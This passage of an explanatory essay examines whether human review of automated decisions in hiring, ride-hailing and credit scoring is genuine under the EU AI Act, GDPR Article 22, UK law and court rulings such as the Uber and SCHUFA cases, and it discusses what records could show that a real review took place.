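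Green wrote about governments, whose algorithms can decide who gets benefits or goes to prison, but the argument applies to employers too. The Act partly addresses it. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on data quality and accuracy. On paper, a provider can't use a recruiter's oversight to excuse software that fails those requirements. But the Act sets no general minimum for accuracy, so a provider has some room to decide which errors to leave to the overseer.

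A defender of human oversight can reply that some arrangements work better than others, and that organisations should test theirs before deployment. Green's own proposal includes a similar condition: before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green calls this institutional oversight because it puts the burden on the agency instead of on the employee overseeing the algorithm.

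Annex IV of the Act requires an assessment of the oversight measures needed, but doesn't state that anyone must test them with real overseers. The annex also requires the provider to document how it measured compliance with the other high-risk requirements. Those include Article 14 on human oversight, so an authority could argue that the provider needs some measure of how well oversight works.

Such a measure is hard to specify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. A checklist is cheap, but a company could complete it without making its reviewers any better at finding errors. An experiment would measure their performance directly, but it takes time and money, and its results may not hold for another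 employer or a later version of the software.

Even a fairly small test might be useful to the retail chain. Twenty recruiters could judge 60 past applications that a panel of experts had already assessed, including 20 on which the software was wrong. Only ten of the recruiters would see the software's recommendations. Each group of ten would make 200 judgements on the applications the software got wrong, enough to estimate the difference between the groups' detection rates to within about ten percentage points, or less precisely if individual recruiters vary a lot. The other 40 applications would show whether recruiters also reject good advice.

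Recruiters would probably be more careful in a test than in their ordinary work, so the chain should treat the result as optimistic. It would also have to choose a minimum detection rate, since the Act doesn't set one. But if recruiters using the software made worse decisions across all 60 applications than those working without it, the chain would have good reason not to deploy it, whatever minimum it had chosen.

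## Court and regulatory tests of whether a human decision was real

The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply yet, but whether a person really made a decision already matters under an older EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment without human intervention.

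A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. It must then offer safeguards, including a way to have a human look at the decision and a way to contest it.

The word "solely" also gives companies room to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply if an employee approves each decision. EU guidelines try to prevent this by requiring more than a symbolic human role. According to Metikoš's summary in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report on automated decisions in the UK, notes that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and that data protection law can also require such review.

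### Uber's two reviewers

Four drivers challenged this defence in Amsterdam after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, three received messages that gave no details of their alleged wrongdoing, and Uber told all four that the decision was final. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there was no personal contact and that the drivers lost a significant part of their income.

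Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated each case using internal protocols and its own experience. It said two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found the human involvement meaningful.

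On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. It held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (as quoted by Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers) and treated the decisions as solely automated.

Uber seems to have given both courts much the same account, but the courts disagreed about what it proved. A description of a procedure shows what employees were supposed to do, but not whether two people opened a particular driver's file, what they found in it, or whether they ever dismissed one of the software's alerts.

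Uber's rule that two employees had to agree could have produced good evidence of whether the human review was real. If each employee dismissed one alarm in five and their verdicts were unrelated, they would disagree on 32% of alarms (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). In practice they would disagree less often, because both would be looking at the same facts. But a log of thousands of cases with no disagreements would suggest that the second employee was copying the first.

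### What the drivers gained

The drivers wanted to know how Uber's software had judged them. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court read this right as applying only to decisions covered by Article 22, so the drivers could get an explanation only if the human review was not real.

Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and the people affected still need an explanation. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority granted a request for an explanation although the decision was not fully automated. The narrow reading also gives companies a reason to add a competent reviewer, since doing so reduces the information they owe people. Metikoš concedes that the court's position is understandable because the wording of Article 15 is unclear.

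The court decided three linked cases that day, which drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. It granted most of the drivers' requests but refused those of one driver. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. They argued that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate.

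Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### Suspensions without a reviewer

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a far larger penalty, a fine of €824,990,000, over Uber's treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine.

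The Dutch regulator fined Uber for decisions that the regulator believed no person had made. Uber's system had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber responded that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

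Both statements could be true if the reviews came after the suspensions. A careful employee who lifts a wrongful suspension after three days has done a real review, but the driver has already lost three days' income because of an automated decision.

Uber also faces a collective claim in the Netherlands. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* sets out the claim that the company breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay for each ride and assigns rides to drivers. Uber could hardly have an employee approve every ride offer, so a defence based on human review would be difficult. The outcome may instead depend on whether a single ride or fare affects a driver significantly, or whether one of the exceptions applies.

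### When a score is already the decision

In the Uber cases, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company. Often, though, one company produces a score and another acts on it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered this arrangement in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes this as the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

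SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

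CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similar degree.

The court held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. The score also met the third condition, a significant effect on the applicant, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low.

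The CJEU was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates it. The court therefore applied Article 22 to the score itself. A bank employee's signature on the refusal does not affect whether SCHUFA has made an automated decision.

The court did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. How often the lender's decisions match the scores is an imperfect measure, because the lender might have refused the same people anyway. Suppose a lender refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 95 of them without seeing the scores, the scores changed very little. If they would have refused only 60, the scores decided the outcome for at least 37 people. The refusal rate is 97% in both cases, so telling the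 cases apart would require some staff to judge applications without the scores.

The same reasoning could apply to the hypothetical hiring software. If recruiters reject almost everyone with a low score, the software's provider may be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though a recruiter sends every rejection. The employer might be unable to supply the missing explanation, for the same reason as the bank.

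### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

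Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, effective from 5 February 2026. The main remaining restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Otherwise, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

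The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, explains the test in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment. The reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate doesn't meet the test. Designing the system doesn't meet it either, because that work happens before anyone applies for the job.

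Most employers in the ICO's inquiry thought their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that in practice they were using it to make solely automated decisions. Managers typically saw a dashboard of scores and selected candidates by hand, but often seemed unlikely to look at the lower-scoring candidates.

The ICO gives the example of a manager whose software marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the green ones, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each one. The same manager may therefore make a real decision about some candidates but not others.

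Employers can either review every candidate properly or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. In the invented retail chain, the software recommends 40 of 400 applicants and wrongly rejects 18 of the other 360. If a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing those 360 would take 18 hours. If the chain automated the rejections and 10% of the rejected applicants contested them, the 36 reviews would take less than two hours. But if suitable applicants were no more likely than others to contest their rejection, those 36 would include only about two of the 18 mistakes.

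The milder UK rule at least gives the chain less reason to pretend a manager decided. An employer that wrongly believes its managers are deciding may do worse than either option, because nobody reads the low-scoring applications or tells the applicants they can object.

The ICO's fuller guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is still a draft. The ICO published it for consultation on 31 March, and it will inform a statutory code of practice.

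### Understanding, information and authority

The table compares the guidance under the original Article 22, the ICO's newer guidance and the 2025 Act's separate test for Britain's intelligence services.

| What the reviewer needs | Guidance under the original Article 22 | ICO's guidance since the 2025 Act | UK test for intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Competence to go against the recommendation | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Not mentioned |
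| Information considered | Must weigh up and interpret the recommendation | Must consider whether the result is appropriate; in one example, the recruiter reads scores, answers and CVs | Not mentioned |
| Authority | Authority to change the decision | Authority and discretion to change it before it takes effect | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence it |

The first column combines Metikoš's summary of the EU guidelines with ICO advice from 2019. The training requirement comes from the draft guidance, as described in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

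The intelligence services have the easiest test to meet. If an officer could have rejected a result but never looked at it, the officer still had an "opportunity" to influence it, so the decision would not count as entirely automated. Under the ICO's test for other organisations, that officer's role would not be meaningful.

Even the stricter tests concern how people review, and none requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of the system's mistakes. The physicians in the heart-sound study would probably have passed, despite the wrong answers they accepted. A court can reasonably find that a person made a decision without finding that the person was good at catching mistakes.

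Formal authority to override a system may also mean little if reviewers risk being penalised for using it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays the ICO's advice that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system. An employer that counts every override as a delay in performance appraisals would undermine that confidence, even if the job description gives reviewers the authority to override.

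### Records that could prove a real review

The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its data protection principles, and the CJEU repeated this in the SCHUFA judgment. A company that relies on human review therefore needs evidence of that review. Four kinds of record would help, though any of them can be misleading.

**Time spent** is better evidence against a real review than for one. Nobody can read a four-page CV in five seconds, so a log of five-second decisions is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. A log of five-minute decisions is weaker evidence of care, since the reviewer may have left the file open while answering emails. Some cases also need little time, such as an applicant for a driving job who has no licence.

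A log of the **evidence opened** can also help. If a manager never opened the red candidates' answers, the manager can't have weighed them. But a manager can open a document without reading it, and a screen that displays everything at once will record every document as opened. The log needs to include what the reviewer could see at the time, because a score may have appeared before the evidence.

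**Reasons given** are most convincing when they contain something the system did not supply. "Low suitability score" only repeats the output, whereas "six years as a shop manager, on page 2" is a fact someone can check. But a reason written after the decision may be unreliable, as the pilots' memories were in the cockpit experiments. A reason recorded before the system's answer appears is better evidence of independent judgement.

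**The rate of changed decisions** seems the most direct measure, but it depends on how often the system is wrong, as with the high approval rates for coding agents. Suppose software makes mistakes in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of them, without changing any correct decisions. The reviewer will change 3% of decisions. The chance of seeing no changes at all is then:

| Cases reviewed | Chance of no changes (0.97ⁿ) |
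|---|---|
| 20 | 54% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 300 | 0.01% |

An unbroken run of 20 approvals is therefore almost no evidence that the human review wasn't real, while a run of 300 would be strong evidence. But if the software was wrong in only one case in 1,000, the same reviewer would have an 84% chance of changing nothing in 300 cases. A company can't interpret its own approval rate without checking a sample of decisions to estimate the software's error rate.

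The ICO's 2019 advice sensibly combines these kinds of evidence. Organisations should watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may count as solely automated. On this approach, a high rate of agreement is a reason to check the other records, which a careful reviewer of a good system can use to show that the review was genuine.

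Averages can't settle an individual complaint. If Uber's team had dismissed 30% of the software's fraud alarms, that would have been good evidence that employees generally did more than approve them. But a driver could still have argued that nobody had looked at the trips in question, and Uber would have needed the record of that driver's case to prove otherwise.
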